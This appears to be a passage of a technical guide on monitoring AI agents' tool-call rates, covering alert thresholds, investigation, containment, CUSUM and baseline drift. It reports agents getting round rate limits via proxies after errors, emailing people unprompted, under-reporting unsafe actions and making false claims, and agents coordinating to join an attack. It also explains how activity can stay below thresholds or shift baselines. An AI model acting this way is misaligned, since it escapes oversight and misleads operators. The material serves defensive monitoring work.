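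By the same reasoning, alerts with a precision of 0.9% are worth investigating if a miss costs more than about 110 times as much as an investigation. A leak of customer records could easily cost that much. But the calculation assumes that someone will investigate all 4,359 alerts carefully, which a small team could not do.

### Conditions that cut false alarms

Like raising the threshold, setting a minimum count reduces false alarms, and it works well for rare functions. Requiring at least 3 calls to delete_record in a minute cuts its false alarms from 25 a day to fewer than two. A minimum of 5 would cut them to about one every ten months, but the detector would not flag a minute with four deletions.

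Requiring several high windows in a row prevents alerts on isolated spikes. If counts in different minutes were independent, delete_record would have three consecutive minutes with two or more deletions about once every four months. Real counts aren't independent, so the improvement will be smaller. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer systems, gives each of its alert rules a "holds for" time. For example, one rule issues a warning only if traffic stays above 50 requests a second for a minute.

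Requiring repeated high scores delays alerts. An agent that exports 12 records a minute will have copied 36 before a three-minute rule raises an alert, and a burst that ends after two minutes never triggers it. For dangerous functions, it is better to alert immediately on a very high score and require repetition only for moderate ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar reason, as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

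The operator can also require the count to exceed a high percentile of the agent's own history. This limits false alarms whatever the distribution, as long as the agent's behaviour doesn't change. At most 10% of past windows can lie above the 90th percentile, so using that percentile would limit false alarms to about 2.4 a day for hourly counts, which is useful, but only to about 144 a day for one-minute counts. For one-minute counts, the operator would need a percentile closer to the 99.9th.

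Grouping repeated alerts into one episode keeps a runaway loop from flooding the queue. *PROVEX* (2025) describes the intrusion detector KAIROS, which links consecutive suspicious 15-minute windows if they involve the same programs or files. KAIROS reported an attack lasting from 11:00 to about 12:15 as one incident instead of five. For call rates, the natural rule is to merge alerts for the same agent and function until a set number of minutes passes without a new one.

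Chance alerts are scattered, so grouping removes few of them. If the detector merges alerts that are within ten minutes of each other, delete_record still produces about 21 false episodes a day instead of 25 alerts. Grouping reduces the number of alerts from real problems much more. Suppose the company's 43 bad windows all come from one loop, and the detector flags 0.001% of good windows. Precision is 47% when counted by window but around 2% when counted by episode, because only one of the roughly 44 episodes is a real incident. Operators should count episodes when estimating workload, since each one takes up somebody's time.

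Thresholds can also depend on how much harm a function can do. Suppose three of the fifteen functions are dangerous, and the company allots them 15 of its 20 daily alerts. Their probability limit rises to about 0.000017, while the limit for the other twelve falls to about 0.0000014. For a function with a Poisson mean of 1.6, 10 calls trigger an alert if the function is dangerous, and 11 if it isn't. The difference is small because the tail of a Poisson distribution falls steeply. It would be larger if calls came in bursts. Neither limit accounts for how many exports the company can tolerate losing.

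### SecureAuth's detector

The volume detector in the agent-monitoring product of SecureAuth, an identity-security company, combines several of these conditions, according to the product's documentation, *Anomalies*. It counts all the tool calls that a user or agent makes in an hour and compares the total with the same hour of the day over the previous 60 days. It scores only increases, using the median and the MAD. An alert requires a score of 3.5 for a user or 5 for an agent, at least 30 calls in the hour, and a total above the subject's own 90th percentile.

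Suppose an agent usually makes about 10 searches and 1.6 exports a minute, so that between 10:00 and 11:00 it has a median of 700 calls and a MAD of 60. The documentation doesn't give the formula for the score, but with the usual constant of 0.6745, the severity levels would start at these totals:

| Severity | Minimum score | Calls in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1,145 |
| Medium | 8 | 1,412 |
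| High | 20 | 2,480 |
| Critical | 40 | 4,259 |

A single minute with 12 exports would not be noticeable in the hourly total. If the agent exported 12 records a minute from 10:00 onwards, the total would pass 1,145 after about 52 minutes, and the agent would already have exported about 625 records. By 11:00 it would have made 1,320 calls, which gives a score of 7.0 and a low severity.

SecureAuth then raises the severity by one level if the subject is also the most extreme among at least 20 peers in the organisation. After that, it lowers the result by one level if the subject has had a busier hour before. In the example, the alert would become medium if no other agent was as unusual, and drop back to low if this agent had once made 1,400 calls in an hour.

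The minimum of 30 calls delays alerts for quiet agents. An agent with a median of 2 calls and a MAD of 1 would reach a score of 5 at 10 calls, but it can't trigger an alert until it makes 30. Its score is then 18.9, so the alert starts at medium severity.

The detector runs about every 15 minutes. When it flags the same subject again for the same reason, it updates the existing alert and raises the severity if the new occurrence is worse. An episode closes after three runs in a row without a recurrence. If a user's anomaly and an agent's anomaly are exact duplicates for the same hour, SecureAuth drops the agent's.

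SecureAuth justifies the higher threshold by saying that agents "run hotter" than users. More frequent extreme hours would justify it, but a higher normal rate doesn't, because the score already compares each agent with its own median and MAD.

Most of the reduction in workload comes from counting calls by the hour and combining all functions, which cuts the number of tests for 200 agents from 4.32 million a day to 4,800. If hourly totals followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.5 would produce about one false alarm a day across all the agents, and a threshold of 5 would produce about one every two years. Real totals will produce more false alarms than this. A company worried about mass exports would still need a separate detector for them.

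SecureAuth raises a medium alert when its policy blocks ten calls in an hour and a high alert at 25, regardless of history. To detect attempts to find out what the policy allows, a separate rule for users raises an alert when the policy blocks five different tools in an hour. An agent that keeps retrying one blocked tool can trigger the first rule but not the second.

### When a fixed limit is better

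A fixed limit suits blocked calls because the company has already decided that none should happen. With a learned baseline, an agent that makes forty blocked calls every hour would count as normal.

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, recommends fixed limits for quantities with a hard ceiling, such as disk space, because these limits need no learning period and can't drift. Fixed limits for agents have the same advantages.

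The limit should depend on how much harm the function can do. If the company can tolerate losing at most 50 customer records an hour, it should set the limit at 50 exports an hour, however many the agent usually makes. If normal work exceeds that number, the company has to change the function or accept more risk. If several agents can export the same records, the limit should apply to their combined exports.

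Software can enforce a fixed limit before a call runs, while an alert on a completed minute comes after the calls. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives a sample policy that allows an agent at most 100 calls a minute and requires two people to approve any deletion or any write to a live system. The post warns that operators must adapt the toolkit's sample configurations before using them. The limit of 100 would be too high for an agent that normally makes 11.6 calls a minute, because the agent could copy more than 5,000 customer records in an hour without reaching it.

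False alarms also do more harm when they block calls, because they interrupt legitimate work. For export_record, the company could send an alert at 11 calls in a minute and block further exports after 50 in an hour. The agent in the running example makes about 96 exports in a normal hour, so the block would stop it every day. Before enforcing the limit, the company would have to give the agent a way to do its job with fewer exports or to get approval for larger batches.

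## Investigating an alert and responding to it

With a budget of 20 false alarms a day, the company's staff have time to investigate each alert. They start with a score and must decide what to do about an agent that may still be making calls. How long that takes depends partly on what the alert contains.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose support-1 makes 12 exports in the minute starting at 14:07. A useful alert would contain the following:

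| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | support-1, version 4.2 |
| Function and minute | export_record, 14:07 UTC |
| Count | 12 attempts, 12 distinct calls |
| Usual value | 1.6 on average, 5 or fewer in 99% of minutes |
| Baseline | Previous 28 days, look-up tasks, version 4.2 |
| Score | 1 in 7 million |
| Sessions | All 12 calls in s-310 |
| Outcomes | 12 successes |
| Records | Links to the 12 calls and the rest of the session |

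The call count and the usual value show the size of the burst to a reviewer who doesn't know what a tail probability is. The alert also includes the baseline because a wrong baseline may have triggered it. If the baseline came from version 4.1, the first step would be to rescore the minute with the right data. The links to the calls matter most, since a reviewer can't judge the calls without reading them.

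A language model can put these figures into words. In their conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how Salesforce monitors the agents on its platform. According to a third party's notes on the talk, the detector scores sessions by how many standard deviations they are from past behaviour, and a language model explains each alert in plain English. The team chose a simple scoring method partly so that the model could explain it accurately. A generated explanation can still be wrong, so the alert should show the figures too.

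### From the score to the calls

The possible harm depends on which function the agent called. An alert about twelve exports that copy personal data out of a database deserves attention before one about twelve searches.

The reviewer then needs to know what task the agent had. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that a log entry can show that an agent opened a file, but the reviewer needs the assignment to tell whether the agent had a reason to open it. Suppose session s-310 began when an employee asked for a copy of one customer's record. That task needs one export, which leaves the other eleven exports unexplained. If the employee had asked for twelve customers' files, the reviewer could close the case in minutes by comparing the customer numbers with the request.

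Next, the reviewer looks for anything that changed shortly before the burst, such as a release, a new tool or a longer queue. Here, the log shows no release, but a search for the customer failed at 14:06:58 with a "not found" error. The first export came five seconds later.

The last step is to find out what the calls did. Their arguments show that the agent exported the records of twelve people with similar surnames, apparently to find the missing customer. If the company doesn't store arguments, the database's log may identify the records. The reviewer also has to check whether the agent then emailed, uploaded or saved the data anywhere. In this example it hadn't yet, but it had already exported records it had no reason to open.

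### Harmless causes and the traces they leave

Many bursts have an ordinary explanation, and the log usually contains enough to test it.

| Cause | Trace in the log | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after errors | Many attempts, few call identifiers, repeated timeouts | Is the number of distinct calls normal? |
| Parallel calls | Several calls from one session at almost the same time | Does the task need all of them? |
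| Batch job | A batch label from the scheduler and a planned start time | Does the number of calls match the number of items? |
| New version | A new version number, then more calls in most sessions | Do other copies of the new version show the same rise? |
| Busy day | More sessions than usual, each with a normal number of calls | Did people send more requests? |

All twelve exports came from one session, s-310. support-1 usually makes 0.2 exports a minute per session, so twelve in a minute would be normal across 60 active sessions.

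Parallel calls are a weaker explanation for an alert than they seem, because an agent that regularly makes calls in batches has those batches in its baseline, and the negative binomial score allows for them. An alert therefore suggests that a batch was larger than usual or that somebody only recently switched on parallel calls.

Each of these causes can also accompany a real problem. A new version may contain a fault, and a hijacked agent can make parallel calls. Even when the cause of the burst is clear, the reviewer should check what the calls did.

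### When an error leads to unsafe behaviour

Even if support-1 was only reacting to an error, its case should stay open, because agents can behave unsafely after ordinary errors. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated errors such as a missing file, a 404 (page not found) or a 429 (too many requests), with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The share was 69.5% after a 404 and 91.7% after a 429, but only 10.6% when a script needed a missing software package.

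In one run, an agent kept getting 429 errors when fetching a data file. It changed the web address to get around stored copies of the page, looked in the Internet Archive, sent requests through another company's proxy and listed the site's pages. This led it to an email address in the site owner's résumé. The agent used the experiment's simulated mail tool to ask the owner for the data, then searched the owner's GitHub account. A rate detector might have flagged the repeated fetches, but it would probably have missed the unsolicited email, which was a single call.

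The researchers count a single retry after a temporary network error as normal. They count repeated attempts to get past a rate limit as circumvention, along with using a proxy or a false browser identity to get in. For a reviewer, the warning sign is a change of address, account or route after a refusal.

Reviewers shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary either. The agents reported only 51% of their medium- and high-severity behaviours to the user.

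The researchers put an error into every run behind the 65% figure, often one with no legitimate way around it, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misbehave in everyday use. Their definition of unsafe behaviour also includes false claims and bad advice. A language model labelled the behaviours, but its labels agreed with the experts' in 96.5% of the cases they checked. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same method found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

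Errors typically made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average than other runs with errors. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was an exception, as its runs with unsafe behaviour after a 404 error averaged 94% fewer steps than its normal runs. In 80 of 120 such tests with GPT-5, Codex made a false or unsupported claim, which requires no extra calls. A low call count after an error therefore doesn't show that the agent behaved well.

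### What one company found in 610 sessions

Most flagged activity may be legitimate because of the base-rate problem. Snowflake, a data software company, reviewed 610 of its own staff's agent sessions that its detector had flagged.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

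Snowflake's detector analyzes whole trajectories, the ordered records of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what resulted, rather than z-scores of call rates. The 3.4% is therefore weak evidence of how precise a rate detector would be. Snowflake also warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, since the detector chose the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria and 26 cases remained unresolved. If all the candidate and unresolved cases were real, the share would rise to 8%.

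The legitimate sessions included security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks, which involve many of the same actions as an attack. A rate detector will probably have the same difficulty with such work, because a call count contains even less context than a trajectory. Snowflake found that the mechanics of an action and the model's confidence were poor substitutes for knowing who had authorised the work.

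### How long an investigation takes

Help Net Security reports that in a survey published by the security company Abnormal AI in November 2026, just over half of respondents said their organisations usually needed at least four hours after detecting a behavioural anomaly to finish the investigation and repair. The question covered all anomalies, including those unrelated to AI. At 12 exports a minute, an agent would copy 2,880 records in four hours.

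In its announcement, Abnormal AI says that 46% of the security professionals surveyed considered themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for an agent. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. According to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining 'normal' agent behavior*, the survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

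These are self-assessments, and the company behind them, Abnormal AI, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a product that monitors agents for unexpected behaviour (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite*, 2026). Cequence (2026), another security vendor, asked organisations about agents that act outside their intended scope. Only 32% said they could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% said they needed hours and manual steps.

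### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

If staff need hours to investigate an alert, the system has to respond in the meantime. The right response depends on how much harm it would do if the alert were false.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The system saves the alert and the session's records | Almost nothing |
| Notify | The agent's owner gets a message | A few minutes of attention |
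| Slow down | The gateway allows at most 2 exports a minute | Legitimate work takes longer |
| Hold the next call | The next export waits for a person's approval | The task stops until someone answers |
| Revoke access | The agent loses its credentials | All its tasks stop, some of them half finished |

Every alert should leave a record, including false alarms. Snowflake's reviewers can confirm a detection, mark it as authorised or ask for more context. They have to give a reason each time, and nobody can overwrite an earlier decision. A history like this helps an operator decide which bursts to remove from the baseline.

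Slowing an agent down limits the damage without stopping its work. At 2 exports a minute, the company would lose 480 records in four hours instead of 2,880. A legitimate batch of 120 records would take an hour instead of ten minutes, which is usually tolerable.

Holding the next call prevents further exports until someone approves them. However, the agent may treat the hold as an error and look for another way to get the data, as the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* did. The gateway should tell the agent that the call is waiting for approval and hold calls to any other function that could export the same records.

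Revoking access is the hardest response to justify with a score alone. If each of the day's 20 false alarms involved a different agent, automatic revocation would wrongly shut down a tenth of the company's 200 agents every day. If one alert in twenty is real, revocation would cause 19 wrongful shutdowns for every real problem it stopped. Because a hold already prevents further exports, revocation is justified only if the additional harm it prevents in the one real case is greater than the harm caused by all 19 wrongful shutdowns.

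Jha and colleagues made a rough estimate of what automatic stops would have cost in their experiment. They calculated what would happen if every run ended after a fixed number of steps:

| Step limit | Unsafe runs prevented | Successful normal runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

None of these limits is attractive. A separate limit for each kind of task would probably work better, since some tasks normally take more steps than others.

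AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends the more aggressive step of revoking credentials automatically when an anomaly is severe enough, because an affected agent can keep running for hours before a person acts. That is a good reason to respond automatically, but a hold is enough for most call-rate alerts. Revocation makes sense when there is other evidence of a serious problem, for example if the exports went to an unknown address, the session contains planted instructions, or the agent tries to get around a hold.

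When revocation is necessary, AWS recommends first saving the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, next blocking its permissions, and then notifying the systems that depend on it so they can switch to a fallback. Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, because the agent could restart with the same permissions. AWS also suggests requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return, and testing the procedure every quarter. According to the notes on the Salesforce talk, Salesforce plans to give customers automatic containment only after its detector has passed an exercise with simulated attacks.

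For support-1, the proportionate response is to hold exports and outgoing email in session s-310, save the records and notify the agent's owner. The other sessions can continue. After the review, the owner could change the search function so that a failed search returns an instruction to ask the employee for more details.

### Using the score to choose what to read

Calculating a call-rate score for every minute takes little compute, but having a language model read every session can take a lot. A layered system uses the score to choose which sessions to read closely.

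Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. Statistical detectors and small machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A reasoning layer then assesses whether those sessions show a threat and generates an explanation. The third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameter history. The service checks for endless loops and repeated retries, among other threats. Because it works from logs, separately from the running agent, it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't hold a call before the call runs.

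The first layer can use a looser limit if a second layer dismisses false alarms. Suppose the company uses the score to select 200 minutes a day instead of 20. The limit on the tail probability rises tenfold, to about 0.000046. The second layer then examines Support-1 at 9 exports in a minute instead of 11, and the clumpy agent from earlier sections at 24 instead of 29. To keep the staff's workload at 20 alerts a day, the second layer has to dismiss nine out of ten selected minutes.

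Assessing an alert well requires information about what the agent was allowed to do. In Snowflake's two-stage version of its detector, a small model screens the trajectories and a more capable one assesses the flagged ones, using added context such as the user's role and authorised scope. In a three-week trial with about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the system found potentially risky activity by every tester but raised no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account.

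The second layer can also dismiss a real problem, so someone should regularly check a sample of the sessions it clears. In its evaluation, Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace, including those the detector had judged benign, and sent disagreements to people. If the second model crashes or returns an unreadable answer, the alert should stay open until another attempt succeeds or a person reads the session.

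## Covering activity that stays below the threshold

An agent that stays just under a per-minute limit raises no alerts. In the running example, a z-score threshold of 3 sets the limit at 1.6 + 3 × 1.10 ≈ 4.9 exports a minute. A steady 4 a minute raises no alert, although it adds up to 5,760 exports a day instead of the usual 2,304. The limit that fitted the budget of 20 false alarms a day raised an alert only at 11 exports in a minute, so a steady 10 a minute, or 14,400 a day, would go unnoticed.

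For each function, an operator can calculate the largest daily loss that could pass without an alert. It is the highest count per minute that raises no alert, multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day and by the number of records one call can affect.

Activity can end up in this gap by accident. Suppose a fault makes the agent export every record twice, raising its average to 3.2 exports a minute. If the counts per minute follow a Poisson distribution, they will reach 11 about twice in three days. The reviewer would then see an isolated spike and could easily miss that the export rate was too high all day.

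### Longer windows

Counting over a longer window narrows the gap. An hour normally contains 96 exports, and if the minutes are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly total is 1.10 × √60 ≈ 8.5. An hour at a steady 4 a minute has 240 exports and scores

z = (240 − 96) / 8.5 ≈ 17

The score is so high because a steady excess adds up in proportion to the number of minutes, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

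| Window | Usual total | Limit at a threshold of 3 | Most exports in a day without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5,760 |
| Hour | 96 | 121.5 | 2,904 |
| Day | 2,304 | 2,429 | 2,428 |

Real totals vary more than this because some hours are busier than others. If the hourly total had a standard deviation of 30, the hour with 240 exports would still score 4.8, but the limit would rise to 186 an hour, or 4,464 a day. The operator should therefore measure the standard deviation from past hourly totals instead of scaling up the per-minute figure.

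A longer window also delays detection. With a sliding hour and a standard deviation of 8.5, the total would pass its limit in the 11th minute after the rate rose to 4 calls a minute. With a standard deviation of 30, that would take 38 minutes.

Hourly counts work best alongside one-minute counts. Javitz and Valdes describe three measures in NIDES that tracked the volume of audit records over periods from about a minute to an hour, to catch both bursts and prolonged activity. For the company with 200 agents and 15 functions each, hourly counts would add 72,000 tests a day to the existing 4.32 million. At a threshold of 4, the added tests would produce about two more false alarms a day if the hourly counts follow a bell curve.

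### Cumulative sums

Choosing a window means guessing how long a problem will last. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this guess by adding up the excess each minute until the total is too large to attribute to chance. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

Simply adding up each count's distance from the mean doesn't work, because the sum wanders further and further from zero even when nothing is wrong. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, explains the two changes that fix this. The program subtracts a small allowance from every score, so that the total tends to sink in normal times, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

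new total = max(0, old total + z − allowance)

An alert fires when the total exceeds a limit. The table uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, both in standard deviations, and covers two ordinary minutes followed by a steady 4 exports a minute.

| Minute | Exports | z-score | Score minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.55 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.19 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
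| 4 | 4 | 2.19 | 1.69 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.19 | 1.69 | 5.07 |

The total passes 5 in the third minute of the higher rate, after 12 exports.

The allowance should be half the rise that the operator most wants to catch. An allowance of 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation, or 1.1 extra exports a minute. Bourazas reports a proof that, for independent, normally distributed values, no other method with the same false alarm rate catches a rise of that size sooner on average.

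The running total also gives the reviewer useful information. The rise probably began just after the total was last at zero, here in minute 3. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for the new rate, which adds the allowance and the average gain per minute to the old mean:

1.6 + 1.10 × (0.5 + 5.07 / 3) ≈ 4.0

An alert that reports "about 4 exports a minute since minute 3" is much easier to investigate than one that reports a total of 5.07.

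The same chapter compares CUSUM with a plain threshold of 3 on individual values. Both methods test for increases and decreases, and the figures are based on a normal distribution.

| Rise in standard deviations | Average observations until an alert, threshold of 3 | Average observations until an alert, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
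| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects small rises much faster than scoring each interval separately, but it detects large ones a little more slowly, so factories often use both methods. A call-rate detector should also use both, keeping the per-minute score to detect bursts.

After the owner repairs and restarts an agent, the running total can start at half the limit instead of zero. If the repair failed, the alert then comes sooner, because a rise of one standard deviation takes 6.4 observations to detect instead of 10.4. The average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 observations to 430.

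### What CUSUM costs in false alarms

A burst detector needs only the upward half of the method. Dropping the downward half doubles the average gap between false alarms from 465 minutes to about 930, but that is still 1.5 false alarms a day for one function. Across the company's 3,000 combinations of agent and function, the total is about 4,600 a day, nearly as many as the 5,800 from a plain threshold of 3. The usual settings come from factories that monitor a few measurements, and the company can't use them unchanged.

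It can work backwards from its alert budget instead. If CUSUM may cause 10 of the 20 daily false alarms, each of the 3,000 totals should run for at least 432,000 minutes between them. For Poisson counts, Bourazas gives a version that adds up the counts themselves. With a usual mean of 1.6 and a raised mean of 4, the allowance is

(4 − 1.6) / (ln 4 − ln 1.6) ≈ 2.62 calls a minute

and a limit of ln(432,000) / ln(4 / 1.6) ≈ 14.2 calls is high enough.

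This limit holds because each minute's contribution to the running total, multiplied by ln(4 / 1.6), is the logarithm of how many times more likely the count is at the raised rate than at the usual one. If the agent is behaving as usual, the chance that the product of these ratios ever reaches 432,000 after a fresh start is at most 1 in 432,000. Fresh starts are at least a minute apart, so false alarms are at least 432,000 minutes apart on average.

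A steady rate of 4 exports a minute adds 1.38 to the CUSUM each minute and triggers an alert in the 11th minute, after 44 exports. A steady 10 a minute triggers one in the second minute. Fitting the budget delays the alert by eight minutes at the lower rate, but CUSUM still catches activity that the per-minute limit of 11 would never have flagged.

These figures depend on a good baseline. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic CUSUM methods often set their limits by assuming that the data's distribution under normal conditions is known or has a simple form. Small errors in the mean matter a great deal because they accumulate every minute. A mean based on twenty counts is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations. If the true mean is that much higher than the estimate, false alarms would come roughly every 170 minutes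 instead of every 930, according to an approximation in Bourazas's slides. A baseline of several weeks makes this error negligible as long as the agent's behaviour is stable.

False alarms also become more frequent when each minute's count tends to resemble the previous one. In one of Bourazas's examples, a false alarm would occur every 200 observations if the values were independent, but occurs every 38 when half of each value's deviation carries over to the next. To correct for this, he predicts each count from the previous ones and adds up the prediction errors. If agents have batches and busy hours, the operator should still replay several weeks of logs and raise the limit until the number of alerts fits the alert budget.

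*Bistable by Construction* (2026), a study of monitors for agents, stresses that CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per observation, not once per unit of time. If the program updates the running total only in minutes with calls, the quiet minutes between batches no longer pull it back towards zero, and ordinary batches can add up to an alert.

Developers have begun to use CUSUM on agents, mostly to monitor things other than call rates. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several measures. *SNAGLINE*, a monitoring package, applies it to tool response times, with the standard settings of 0.5 and 5. By default, the package can raise alerts after only five measurements, which would be far too few for call counts.

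Settings that work for one agent may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule to detect drift in conversations with GPT-4o mini, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3. Conversation drift differs from call rate, but the result is a good reason to repeat the replay whenever an agent gets a new model.

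### Activity spread over functions or agents

A total can be unusual even when none of its parts is. In her 1987 paper, Denning explained this using password failures, which she wanted to count both for each user and across all users. Many guesses at one account's password show up in that account's count, but one guess at each of many accounts leaves each account's count normal and only the total high.

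The same applies to agents. Suppose ten agents each make 3 exports a minute instead of the usual 1.6. Each agent's score is an unremarkable 1.3, but their total is 30. The usual total is 16, with a standard deviation of 3.46, so the total's score is 4.0. Only the total reveals this increase, but it is a poor way to find one agent's burst, so the detector needs both the total and the per-agent counts. Javitz and Valdes likewise had NIDES keep profiles for individual users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole.

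Agents have already coordinated their activity. The evaluation organisation METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Totals over many agents are less sensitive than they look, because agents get busy at the same times. If each of the company's 200 agents raised its rate by one standard deviation, the total's z-score would be 14 if their counts were independent. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents, it would be 3.1, and adding more agents could not raise it above 3.2. The remedy is to remove the variation the agents share, for example by comparing exports per active session.

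A total across functions works best when the functions can cause the same harm. For example, the three ways of sending out customer data each scored 2.2 but together scored 3.8. NIDES instead averaged the squares of its measures' scores. Three z-scores of 2.2 give an average of 4.8, compared with about 1 in normal times. Squaring can detect odd combinations in which one count rises and another falls, but it is weaker than a plain total when all the counts rise together. Under a bell curve, chance alone would produce a result as extreme as three scores of 2.2 about once in 400 minutes using the squares and once in 14,000 minutes using the plain total.

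The operator can also group calls by what they access. A daily count of exports from the customer table, by any agent through any function, tracks the harm the company is worried about and still works if the task moves to a new agent. Hourly company-wide totals for each of the fifteen functions add only 360 tests a day, so they hardly affect the alert budget.

### Baselines that absorb a slow rise

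CUSUM and longer windows can catch a small excess only if the baseline stays fixed. A rolling baseline is computed from the agent's recent calls, so when the call rate climbs slowly, the baseline mean climbs with it and the difference stays small.

Suppose an agent's exports grow by 1% a day and its daily totals have a standard deviation equal to 15% of their mean. The table compares a rolling 28-day baseline with a fixed baseline that uses data from before the growth began.

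| Days of growth | Exports a minute | Rolling mean | Score against the rolling baseline | Score against the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 2.3 | 2.0 | about 1 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 3.2 | 2.8 | about 1 | 6.7 |
| 140 | 6.4 | 5.6 | about 1 | 20 |

The score against the rolling baseline stays at about 1 however long the growth lasts. Such growth usually happens because the company has more customers, but a fault that slowly gets worse would look the same.

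An attacker could also shift a baseline on purpose. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that keeps learning its average from data an attacker can partly control. They showed that contaminating this data works when the attacker is unconstrained, but that well-chosen external constraints put a strict upper bound on its effect.

The simplest defence is to keep a frozen reference alongside the rolling baseline and compare the two every week. The frozen reference will go out of date, but that matters less for a weekly comparison, which is meant to make somebody explain the difference. If the explanation is good, that person approves a new reference, and the old one stays on file because a series of small approved changes could otherwise hide a large one.

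A limit on how fast the baseline can change is the kind of constraint that Kloft and Laskov call for. The program could let the baseline mean rise by at most 10% a month without approval. The limit has to be tight, since even 10% a month lets the mean triple in a year, while 5% lets it rise by 80%. When the agent's real rate outgrows the capped baseline, scores rise, and the owner has to deal with the change instead of the program adding it to the baseline without approval.

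The third precaution is to check data before it enters the baseline. DuMouchel (1999), in *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities*, proposed a rule for a detector that compared each block of 100 commands with the user's past habits. A run of blocks could update the user's profile only if neither the run nor the blocks just before and after it had raised an alarm. Checking the neighboring blocks helps because an intrusion may begin before the first alarm and continue after the last one.

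DuMouchel tested the detector by inserting other people's commands into the histories of 50 users. Of 487 simulated intrusions, 38 never raised an alarm, so this rule alone would not have kept those 38 out of the profiles. For call rates, a rule based on alarms likewise protects the baseline from bursts but not from activity below the limit, so it has to be used together with the frozen reference. The rule also discards legitimate bursts, which the operator should put back once a reviewer has cleared them.

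### Single harmful calls

No measure of rate can detect a single harmful call. One deletion in a minute is normal for an agent that averages 0.2 a minute, whether it removes a duplicate record or the record of the company's largest customer. Longer windows, CUSUM and totals have the same limit because they count calls without considering what each one does.

Protection against activity below the threshold has to come from limits on what each call can do. For each function, the operator can estimate the most harm one call could cause. If export_record copies one record, 4 calls in a minute can export at most 4 records. If it accepts a list of up to 500 customers, the same 4 calls can export 2,000, and the per-minute limit offers little protection. If each call is capped at one record, or at ten, the limit on calls also limits the harm. Where the agent needs larger exports, the detector should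 count records instead of calls, and the gateway should check the size of the request before running it.

A function needs narrower permissions if a single call to it could do unacceptable harm. An agent that answers customers' questions doesn't need to delete tables, and removing that permission causes no false alarms. An email function can reject any address that doesn't already belong to the customer in question.

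Human approval is for calls that the agent sometimes needs to make but nobody could undo. It works only while such calls are rare. At 0.2 deletions a minute, an agent that runs all day would ask for 288 approvals, and people who approve something every five minutes soon stop reading the requests. A better design lets the agent mark a record as deleted and keeps the data for 30 days. Only permanent deletions, which should be rare, then need approval.

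A person may still approve a harmful request that looks reasonable, so the approval request should show the exact record, file or recipient as the gateway received it, not just the agent's description of the action.

### Keeping the threshold secret

An operator may keep the threshold secret in the hope that these gaps will matter less. Secrecy makes it harder for an outsider to judge how much activity would attract attention, and it takes little effort to keep the settings out of public documents and out of the agent's reach.

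Keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent accidents, since a faulty agent that exports every record twice isn't reacting to the limit. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Many products publish their default settings, the staff who handle alerts have to know the limits, and each time a gateway holds or refuses calls, the caller can infer roughly where the limit lies.

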